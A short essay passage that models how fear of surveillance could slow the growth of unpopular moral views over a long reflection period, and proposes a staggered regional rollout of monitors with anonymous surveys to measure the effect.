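Even a small effect could matter over a long reflection period. Suppose 1,000 people hold an unpopular moral view, and their number grows by 10 per cent each decade because they persuade slightly more people than they lose. After a century there would be about 2,600 of them. If fear of surveillance reduced each decade's growth factor by 15 per cent, from 1.1 to 0.935, there would be only about 510. A view that was spreading quickly would still grow after the same reduction, so surveillance would mainly suppress ideas that were only just gaining ground, as abolitionism and many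 other moral reforms were at first.

Enforcers could test whether monitoring reduces the variety of moral views by introducing monitors region by region, in random order. Researchers could then use anonymous surveys to compare the variety of views in regions with and without each monitor. The comparison would have to begin before the monitors covered everyone, and some regions would have to stay free of them long enough for researchers to see whether the difference grew.
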